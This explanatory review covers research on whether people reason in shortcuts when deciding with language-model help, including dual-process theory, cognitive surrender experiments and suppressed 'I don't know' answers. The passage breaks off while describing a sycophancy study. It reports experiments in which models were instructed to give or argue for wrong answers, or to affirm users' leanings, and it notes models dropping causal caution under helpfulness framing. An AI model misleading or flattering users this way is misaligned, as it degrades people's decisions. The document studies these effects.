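# Shortcut thinking when people decide with the help of language models: what is and is not established

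## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from large collections of text to produce written answers to almost any question. People use them for homework, purchases, medical worries and decisions at work, and psychologists, computer scientists and journalists have asked whether this makes people think in shortcuts. Much of the discussion uses two terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, for example, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users tend to process an AI system's explanations through System 1. His claim is about how people take in an answer. Others with the same worry mean that the models themselves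 reason badly, or that users are losing the habit of reasoning, and those claims need different evidence.

### One puzzle and three claims

Take a person who gives a chatbot this puzzle: a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? The chatbot answers "10 cents" and the person writes down 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. (A current model would very probably get this one right, since the puzzle is famous, but a wrong answer makes the distinctions easier to see.) Someone who blames the mistake on shortcut thinking could mean any of the following:

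- Claim A: the model reasoned by a shortcut. It relied on a few salient inputs or surface patterns, here two round numbers that invite subtraction, where the task calls for weighing more.
- Claim B: the user accepted the answer on a superficial ground, such as its confident tone or tidy layout.
- Claim C: the user's own reasoning became shallower, with less checking and less working out, either on this puzzle (compared with what the same person would have done alone) or on later problems.

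Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the model produces "10 cents" from a surface pattern, and the user works the sum on paper and rejects it. Then only claim A is true. Suppose instead that the model sets up the equation properly and arrives at 5 cents, and the user copies the answer because it looks professional. Then claim B is true and claim A is false. Claim C may well be false too, because without a chatbot this user might have written down the first number that came to mind, and copying is no shallower than that.

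Claim C can be true on its own. A bookkeeper might have compared a model's sums with her own for a year and found the model's reliable. The model's working is sound, and she has good reason to accept it. But if, after another year without practice, she guesses at sums she once worked out, her reasoning has become shallower.

### Heuristics and the two kinds of thinking

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses little of the available information. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives a standard example. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the chance of winning is 9% with the large tray and 10% with the small one. If the large tray held 11 red marbles, choosing the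 tray with more red marbles would give the better chance, with less effort than working out the ratios.

A heuristic can be efficient or misleading depending on where a person applies it. One school of psychologists, best known through Gerd Gigerenzer, goes further and regards heuristics as rational tools, because when information is hard to get or unreliable, a rule that ignores most of it can do as well as an elaborate calculation, or better. Accepting a model's arithmetic because its last fifty sums were right is also a heuristic. Whether it is a good one depends on the model and on how serious a mistake would be.

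Dual-process theory places heuristics within a broader account of the mind, and Güss and Powell (2026) still count it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. Its defenders make narrower claims than popular summaries suggest. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes because "System 1" wrongly suggests a single system in the brain. On their account, a Type 1 process runs by itself and supplies a default answer. A Type 2 process uses working memory (the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information) and allows hypothetical thinking, which may or may not change the default answer.

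They treat the other features on the usual lists, including speed and accuracy, as common but not defining. They reject the belief that intuition always causes the errors and deliberation always produces the right answers, and they deny that a fast response must be intuitive. So if a user accepts a chatbot's answer in two seconds, we can't conclude from the speed alone that no deliberate thinking took place.

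### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, which researchers on AI advice often use. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) assembled three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the tempting step is to subtract $1.00 from $1.10, which gives 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so 2x + 100 = 110 and x = 5. The tempting answer is easy to check because a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat differ by only 90 cents.

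Frederick had reasons to think that "10 cents" comes to mind first. It was by far the most common wrong answer. People who answered correctly had often crossed out a 10 next to their 5, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents thought the puzzle was easier. They estimated that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly estimated 62%. And people did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (2x + 13 = 37, so the bagel costs 12 cents), but people are more likely to calculate with these numbers.

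Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, 33% solved none of the three puzzles and 17% solved all of them. The average number correct ranged from 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to 0.57 at the University of Toledo. Wrong answers are therefore very common without AI, and many people who copy "10 cents" from a chatbot would have written it anyway.

The main criticism of dual-process theory affects how to read these scores. De Neys objects to the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can reach the correct answer on such puzzles. In two-response studies, participants first answer under time pressure, often while holding something in memory, then answer again without a time limit. If exclusivity were right, people who finish with 5 cents should mostly start with 10. These studies typically find instead that people who end up correct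 were often correct at the first attempt. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy across many classic reasoning tasks only from 62% to 52%.

People can also give a wrong answer after plenty of deliberation. In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem, and found that the wrong intuition often survived whatever further reflection the researchers could induce. Many people kept their answer even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Since people can also answer correctly without deliberating, the score is only a rough guide to how much they thought.

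Some critics would drop the two types. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, argue that the features assigned to each type do not always occur together. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* uses the same puzzle to illustrate their point. People cannot control which answer comes to mind first, but it comes only if they intend to solve the problem, so the response is both uncontrollable and intentional. Evans and Stanovich can fairly reply that they never made those features part of the definition. Claim C does not depend on who is right, because it can be stated in terms of how much a person checks and works out, without mentioning systems.

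### Reliance, automation bias and offloading

Reliance means acting on a model's answer, regardless of how one feels about the model. The definition excludes feelings because they are a poor guide to how well people perform with a model's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. Participants put more trust in explanations that listed ingredients, but they were better at catching the AI's errors when the explanations showed similar meals.

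Overreliance is following a model's wrong answer when one's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. A person who has no idea of the answer and no way to check it makes a mistake by following bad advice, but does not overrely. People can also err in the other direction by ignoring correct advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Research on it grew out of aviation, where designers had added automated aids to cockpits to reduce human error. In the NASA report *Automation*, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one of her experiments, 80 undergraduates worked through a simplified flight simulation, some with an automated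 monitoring aid and some without. The aid failed to flag six of 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those with only the instruments missed 0.18.

The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when its instructions were correct 94% of the time. The group with the aid still handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 against 83.68. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while causing errors that people would rarely make without it.

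There are similar examples in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. It also cites radiologists who misclassified mammograms after suggestions from a purported AI program, and faulty alerts that increased prescribing errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency. With complacency, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

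Cognitive offloading is a broader term for handing a mental task to an external aid, such as a calculator, often deliberately and sensibly. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. An observer who sees only the final answer cannot tell the two apart, because in both cases the person types in the puzzle and writes down the result.

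### What each claim needs as evidence

Neither a wrong answer nor a right one settles claim A. A model that answers wrongly may lack a fact, and a model could answer "5 cents" correctly because the bat-and-ball puzzle and its solution appear all over its training text. A better test is to change the task slightly and see what happens to the output. If the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, then the ball does cost 10 cents, and a model that still answers 5 has matched a pattern.

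Researchers can also hold the facts fixed and change the request. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models avoided a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice. A short request to reconsider the causal question restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so the models could produce the more careful answer. Results like these cover only the model's output and don't show whether any user would have followed it.

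Testing Claim B requires faulty-advice trials, in which researchers arrange for the model's answer to be wrong, because careful and careless users give the same answer when the model is right. To find out why people accept an answer, researchers also need to randomly vary a surface feature, such as length or tone, while keeping the substance the same. They also need an unaided baseline, which is how people perform on the same questions without a model. Suppose 40% of people write the wrong answer, "10 cents", on their own and 55% write it after a chatbot recommends it. The advice then accounts for 15 percentage points, so reporting that 55% "followed the wrong answer" would badly overstate its effect. It also helps to let participants answer "I don't know", because someone who has to give an answer may use the model's as the best guess available.

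The baseline is useful only if researchers assign access to the model at random. People who choose to consult a chatbot may find the puzzles harder or enjoy them less than people who do not, so comparing users with non-users mixes those differences with the model's effect. Even with random assignment, if participants can decide when to consult the model, the two groups as a whole are comparable, but the participants who consulted it are still self-selected.

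Claim C needs all of this, and it needs a measure of people's thinking as well as their answers. Every available measure has a weakness. Response time is easy to record, but De Neys points out that no number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation. Asking people to think aloud reveals more, but Buçinca and colleagues found that it may make them try harder. Asking them afterwards is even riskier. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots flying airline-type flight scenarios, the pilots were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

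Traces that people leave while they work, such as a crossed-out figure or a source they opened, are harder to distort. Researchers can also ask for each person's own answer before showing the model's. This gives a baseline for each participant, but it also makes people think about a question they might otherwise have passed straight to the chatbot.

Testing the claim that shallower thinking lasts requires a later test without the model. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups that practise on similar problems for the same length of time, one with the model and one without, and then give both groups new problems to solve without it. A test a few minutes later might detect only a temporary drop in effort, so the delay should match the claim, and a delay of weeks or months gives better evidence of a lasting change. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,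 Sánchez (2026) also calls for measuring clinicians' performance directly, both with and without assistance.

Even a clear fall in later scores would not show what caused it. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A doctor who does worse without the aid may be thinking as carefully as before but have forgotten some medical knowledge, so the later test also needs its own measure of thinking.

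## The case that people let the model reason for them

Some psychologists think that, besides being tempted to accept bad answers, people who can ask a chatbot often never start to reason about the question and then treat the chatbot's conclusion as their own. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, who posted their paper on cognitive surrender in January 2026, have developed this view in the most detail. They defend claim B and the immediate version of claim C, in which people think less about the problem in front of them. They also worry about a lasting change, but their experiments don't test for one.

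### A third system

Shaw and Nave criticize dual-process theory for assuming that all thinking happens inside the head. They add a "System 3", meaning reasoning that an AI system does and a person can call on. It is external (it runs on computers and users cannot observe it by introspection), automated, data-driven (so its mistakes reflect gaps and biases in the training data), and dynamic (it responds to what the user types).

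Nave's reason for treating this as more than a new tool is effort. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), he gives the example of multiplying 1,347 by 12, which most people could do but some won't bother with unless someone pays them. A chatbot offers what looks like careful analysis for about as little effort as a hunch. If people weigh effort when deciding whether to deliberate, having a chatbot within reach should change how often they deliberate. Nave makes this point in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, saying that the mere existence of the third system changes how people use the other two.

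Shaw and Nave separate offloading from surrender by whether a person's own reasoning stays active. For example, someone who sets up the equation for the bat-and-ball puzzle, asks a chatbot to solve it and checks the result against the puzzle is offloading, because her reasoning directs the work before and after the chatbot's contribution. Someone who glances at the puzzle, pastes it into the chat and writes down whatever comes back is surrendering. Shaw and Nave use another term, "autopilot", for someone who doesn't even glance at the puzzle.

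In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds the condition that someone who surrenders adopts the AI's decision without recognising that they have let the AI decide.

Surrender clearly overlaps with automation bias. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to specific errors of omission and commission, while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the machine, in which deliberate thinking stops. It is unclear how much this distinction adds in practice, because Skitka's commission errors already included following a wrong instruction without checking it, and an experiment that counts such errors looks much the same under either name. The new part is the claim that the person stops thinking deliberately.

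Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational", and Nave told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Their claim is about who does the reasoning, so a person can surrender and still get the right answer.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

All three experiments used seven puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in versions that Nave and a colleague had reworded to make them less familiar. Participants typed in their answers. Those with access to AI had a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could use it as much or as little as they liked. When someone asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It answered normally on any other subject.

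The choice of wrong answer affects how to interpret the results, because a participant whose first thought was "10 cents" had no disagreement to alert them when the chatbot also said "10 cents". But anyone who wanted to check could have found the error with a few seconds of arithmetic and no special knowledge.

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 359 participants in a university laboratory to solve puzzles alone (121 people) or with access to the chatbot (238 people). People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly on trials where it was set to be accurate and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. The last figure is important to their case because it shows that people with a faulty chatbot did about 14 percentage points worse than people without one. It covers every faulty trial, including those on which the participant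 never opened the chat, so the comparison is still between randomly assigned groups.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the trials (54.4% of those with accurate advice and 52.8% of those with faulty advice). Once they had, they followed accurate advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw gives the 79.8% figure as "over 80%" in his interview with Knowledge at Wharton. It overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because it includes people who would have answered wrongly without it.

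Nave told The Capitol Forum that the two signs of surrender are doing worse than without the AI and feeling surer. At the end of Study 1, participants rated their overall confidence, which averaged 65.3% among those who had worked alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot. Some of that 11.7-point difference was justified, because people with the chatbot got about 51% right across accurate and faulty trials, about five points more than people without it. But those who received more faulty trials were not reliably less confident than those who received fewer, which is hard to explain if people were keeping track of how well they were doing.

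### Hurrying people, and paying them

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of having less time to think by limiting 228 of 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, placed at random, which served as the unaided baseline. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on that puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with the chatbot available.

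The time limit didn't obviously push people towards the AI, although the researchers had expected it to. Participants opened the chat slightly less often under the limit (49.9% of trials, compared with 53.9% without it) and followed faulty advice at about the same rate (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). Accuracy fell most among people who opened the chat once or never, from 51.5% to 34.0%. Those who used it at least twice lost eight or nine percentage points, whether its advice was right or wrong.

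Shaw and Nave also say that an accurate chatbot "buffers" the effects of time pressure. This holds for overall accuracy, since participants who used the chat at least twice got 71.3% right under the time limit when its advice was accurate, far better than unaided participants did with unlimited time. It is less clear that the chatbot made people less sensitive to time pressure. Regular users' accuracy fell less than that of people who avoided the chat, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed in other ways. In the pooled data from all three studies, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on unaided puzzles and on puzzles with accurate advice.

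In Study 3, 238 of the 450 online participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. The aim was to get them to think harder. Among participants who opened the chat, those with pay and feedback rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also accepted accurate advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not simply more suspicious of everything the chatbot produced.

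Rejections more than doubled, which suggests that much of the deference depended on how hard people were trying. Yet accuracy on faulty trials reached only 45.5%, while participants with the same pay and feedback got 64.2% right on the puzzle they did alone. The gap between accuracy alone and accuracy with faulty advice was therefore about 19 points with pay and feedback and 12 points without. Each person did only one unaided puzzle, so the widening deserves little weight, but the gap didn't close. Participants got both pay and feedback or neither, so the study can't separate their effects.

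Shaw and Nave offer Study 3 as evidence against a simpler explanation, that people follow a rule such as "the AI is usually right". They argue that if people were only following such a rule, seeing the AI make mistakes should weaken it. The rule did weaken, but it did not disappear. However, participants had only six puzzles with advice, about three of them with faulty advice, in which to learn that a well-known chatbot had become unreliable, and anyone who skipped the chat on some of them learned even less.

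Study 3 also measured confidence better, by asking for a rating after every answer. Confidence averaged 82.2% on puzzles with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of being correct, but people were about equally confident whether the chatbot's advice was right or wrong.

Shaw and Nave pooled the three studies with a small online sample from Study 1, for a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They then looked at the trials in which the participant had opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. In 73.2% of these, the participant followed the wrong answer, which they counted as surrender. In 19.7%, the participant rejected it and answered correctly, which they counted as offloading. The other 7.1% were "failed overrides", in which the participant rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. With pay and feedback,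 surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

These labels go beyond what the researchers observed. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, even though they gave it more than "minimal scrutiny".

### Who follows bad advice

People differed a good deal in how they responded. Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI with a three-item questionnaire, need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking) with a five-item one, and fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) with a two-minute test of 13 questions. On the trials they sorted into surrender or offloading, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had 4.36 times the odds of surrender. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition had 0.46 times the odds, and for fluid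 intelligence the figure was 0.37.

People who are good at puzzles can more often find the right answer themselves, which gives them something to check the chatbot's answer against. This is a simpler explanation for the finding on fluid intelligence than the idea that trusting people stop thinking while thoughtful people don't. In Study 2, the more able participants did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not avoiding it. People who used it regularly scored about the same on the intelligence test as people who avoided it (6.12 and 6.16 out of 13).

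The trust finding is harder to explain that way. In Study 1, participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave gave the questionnaires after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported high trust because they had just spent several minutes relying on the chatbot, particularly in the conditions where nobody told them it had been wrong.

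### The disappearing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's experiments did not include declining to answer among their outcomes, although sensible people do this when they lack the knowledge to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this behavior, with 3,132 participants in total.

The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language models tend to invent them. The researchers wanted unreliable advice, so they used Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time, whereas more capable models got several of the questions right. They did not tell participants which model it was. Participants could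 leave any question blank or write "I don't know", and the researchers counted both, along with random typing, as suspending judgement.

In Study 1a, participants without AI suspended judgement on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed recorded replies from Study 1a instead. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

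The other three studies varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. In the paid conditions, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10 and declining to answer cost nothing. Study 2 stated this rule once and included a confidence rating after each answer. Study 3 dropped the ratings and repeated the rule with every question. Study 4 displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now often do, whereas the earlier studies let people choose whether to ask for it.

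| Study | Pay depends on accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The most telling result is that correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the studies among participants who were not paid for accuracy. If people had used the advice only where they would otherwise have written "I don't know", they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some participants gave up answers they knew or could have worked out.

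Two of the 18 recorded replies matched answers that the researchers accepted as correct (a white kit for the football team and a green turtle in *Momo*), so someone who copied a randomly chosen reply to every question would be right about 11% of the time. Participants who had AI and were not paid for accuracy were right 10%, 11% and 7% of the time. These rates are close to 11%, which suggests that copying may have been nearly universal.

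Confidence was higher with AI even though accuracy fell, so none of the rise was justified. In Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it when nothing was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when money was. This rise was much larger than the one Shaw and Nave found. Psychologists would not normally expect advice to have this effect, because people usually give too little weight to other people's advice and become less sure when a source contradicts their own tentative answer.

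The money had some effect. In Study 2, participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions when they could lose money and 5.44 when they couldn't. In all three studies, participants with AI were more accurate when paid. But under the payment rule, the averages in Study 2 imply that a participant with AI would still have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for a participant without AI and nothing for someone who left every question blank.

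In their preregistration (the plan researchers file before collecting data), Marcoccia and colleagues had more specifically predicted that stakes would make people more willing to say "I don't know" and that access to AI would weaken this effect. This negative interaction between AI and stakes did not appear in any of the three studies (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78). In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" by nine percentage points among people without AI and by six among people with it. So people with a chatbot still cared about consequences, and they responded to the money about as much as everyone else did, but from a starting point near zero. The researchers infer that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but leaves their capacity to use it intact. This is a milder conclusion than some of the talk about surrender suggests.

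They seem to claim too much when they say that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Whether it was sensible to rely on the tool depends on what participants had reason to believe, and nobody had told them it was unreliable. The experiments also covered only one kind of trivia. Nobody knows yet whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right.

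### Follow-ups by other researchers

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have repeated either set of experiments exactly. The closest thing to a direct replication is Study 1b, in which Marcoccia and colleagues repeated their own first study with recorded replies.

They also cite Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, in connection with cognitive surrender. That paper, which shares an author with Shaw and Nave's, tests which advice people prefer. It can't show surrender, because there was no wrong answer to accept. The researchers showed 642 people moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* advice column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert over an AI. When other participants read the columnist's advice and GPT-4's side by side, 53.2% of choices favoured the columnist's with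 labels and 46.3% without. The first group was saying whom they would rather ask and the others which text was more useful, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They do suggest that reluctance to consult AI on moral questions may lessen once people read its advice.

The closest independent follow-up is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In its four preregistered experiments, people first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability and similar topics, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion tested how much people still listened to it.

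In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the model persuaded 95% of those for whom it had been right on the first four and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong on all four. In Experiment 2, participants weren't told the answers, and the model persuaded 90% of the first group and 89% of the second. Without feedback, people who had received only bad advice were about as easy to persuade as those who had received only good advice.

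Unsure people are easy to sway, so Experiment 3 made the test much harder by changing the fifth question. It was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the model persuaded 67% of participants to give up their correct answer if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback therefore protected people from a previously bad adviser but made it easier for a previously good one to mislead them.

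These results support Shaw and Nave on several points. People trusted the model at first and lost trust only when they had evidence against it. Those with a higher need for cognition were better at resisting it. In Experiment 4, language models also persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% compared with 65%).

But in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 3, just 17% of participants who saw only a one-line message giving the model's answer switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. If people were simply handing over the decision, the bare answer should have worked nearly as well. Either the arguments mattered, which means people were listening to them, or it is much harder to hand over a question that one has already answered. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, could open the chat before forming any view.

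### The argument at its strongest

People in Study 1 could have checked the chatbot's answers to the puzzles with simple arithmetic. Participants working alone solved nearly half of the puzzles, but those with a faulty chatbot solved fewer than a third. Wrong advice therefore displaced correct answers that people were able to reach themselves. The film questions show the same loss, and there people also stopped using an option that would have protected them and had no downside. This argument doesn't require that chatbots are usually wrong or that relying on them is foolish.

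People who are doing badly often feel unsure and look again, which tends to correct ordinary carelessness, but people in these experiments felt surer. According to Wharton Executive Education, the sense that something doesn't add up normally prompts deeper thought, and AI seems to suppress it. Pay and feedback helped, but few people are paid for each correct answer, and most advice about health, careers or relationships comes without feedback on whether it is correct. In this respect, Jones and colleagues' second experiment is probably closer to everyday use than their first.

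People have always deferred to doctors and lawyers, but Shaw argues that a human expert covers one field, keeps office hours and often shows uncertainty, whereas a chatbot will answer confidently on almost anything at any time. He also describes to The Capitol Forum how sensible offloading could turn into surrender. A person has a chatbot write code, sees that the code works, and starts relying on it in areas where it is less accurate and mistakes are harder to notice, such as mental health. Each step seems reasonable given the last, but someone who has stopped checking has no good way to find out when deferring is no longer a good idea.

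Nave also predicts that people who let everything pass through their minds with little processing will slowly get worse at judging and thinking, much as people who never need to walk become unfit. Shaw and Nave describe their experiments as a snapshot of a single set of exposures and call for studies that follow people over time.

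## The case that most reliance on models is sensible

People defer every day to sources they could not easily check, such as train timetables, pharmacists and calculators. The view opposed to Shaw and Nave's is that a chatbot that is usually right belongs with these sources. Someone who holds this view can accept that people follow many wrong answers in faulty-advice trials, because anyone who follows a reliable source will follow its occasional errors too. Checking every answer could easily take more effort than catching those errors is worth.

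Shaw and Nave concede much of this. They write that in areas such as risk assessment, deferring to a statistically superior system may be "adaptive or even optimal". Shaw similarly says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the key issue is calibration, roughly whether people's trust matches the system's reliability. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a well-calibrated person would check, and whether ordinary users come close to that.

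### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose someone has a model's answer and is wondering whether to check it. Let a be the chance, as she sees it, that the answer is right. Let d be the chance that a check would correct the answer if it is wrong, and V the value of having a right answer instead of a wrong one. Without a check she ends up right with probability a. With a check she ends up right with probability a + (1 − a) × d. So a check pays when

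cost of the check < (1 − a) × d × V

Shaw and Nave's third study paid a bonus of $0.20 for each correct answer, so let V = $0.20 (ignoring the lottery entry), and suppose that d = 0.5, so a check corrects half of all errors. If a participant believes the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $0.20, or half a cent. If she believes it is right half the time, as it actually was, a check is worth five cents. If she values her time at $12 an hour, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.5 seconds in the first case or 15 seconds in the second. Nobody can check a puzzle like the bat and ball in 1.5 seconds, but 15 seconds might be enough.

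On these numbers, a participant who already trusted the chatbot made the right choice in copying its answer, given what she believed. If she made a mistake, it was in her estimate of a. The result also depends heavily on the stakes. If $1,000 depends on the answer, a check is worth $25 even when the model is right 95% of the time.

Seeing the chatbot fail should lower a, but only gradually. Imagine someone whose trust rests on just 20 earlier answers, 19 of them right. After three more right answers and three wrong ones, her record stands at 22 out of 26, or about 85%, and a check is worth a cent and a half. So participants who kept deferring after they saw mistakes could still have been following a sensible rule. (A sharper participant might notice that all the mistakes were on one kind of puzzle, and give her experience with other questions less weight.)

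People who check also sometimes talk themselves out of a right answer. The rule leaves this out, and including it strengthens the case for deferring. At a = 0.95 and d = 0.5, checking corrects 2.5% of all answers. If it also makes the person reject 3% of the right answers, it turns 2.85% of all answers from right to wrong, and they would do better not to check even if checking took no time or effort.

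Some evidence suggests that people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort or brings a larger reward. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants. Overreliance fell when the researchers raised the bonus for doing the task properly, and it rose when they made the AI's explanations harder to understand, which made checking more work. On harder tasks, where working alone took more effort, people who saw explanations overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Participants would also give up some money to work with an AI that explained itself more clearly. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". These adjustments are in the right direction, which counts against the idea that people have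 simply stopped thinking, but they don't show that people check the right amount.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers how long to spend checking as well as whether to check. In his example, a worker checks a model's draft. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 divided by 600 − 10).

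Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, but less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, a worker who checks for the right length of time lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, so the better model makes her faster without making her work more accurate. If future evidence shows that people check less than they used to, they may be responding sensibly to more reliable models.

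Even Shaw and Nave's first study offers some support for this view. If participants would have behaved the same way however often the chatbot was right, access to it would raise their average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, compared with about 46% alone.

### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

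In a faulty-advice trial, researchers decide how often the advice fails, so the trial can't show whether ordinary advice helps people on balance. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, using model answers with no planted errors. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decision tasks each, from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. Some tasks had a right answer, such as working out a taxpayer's bill from simplified tax schedules, while others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

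Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or to talk to one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and each conversation lasted two and a half to four minutes.

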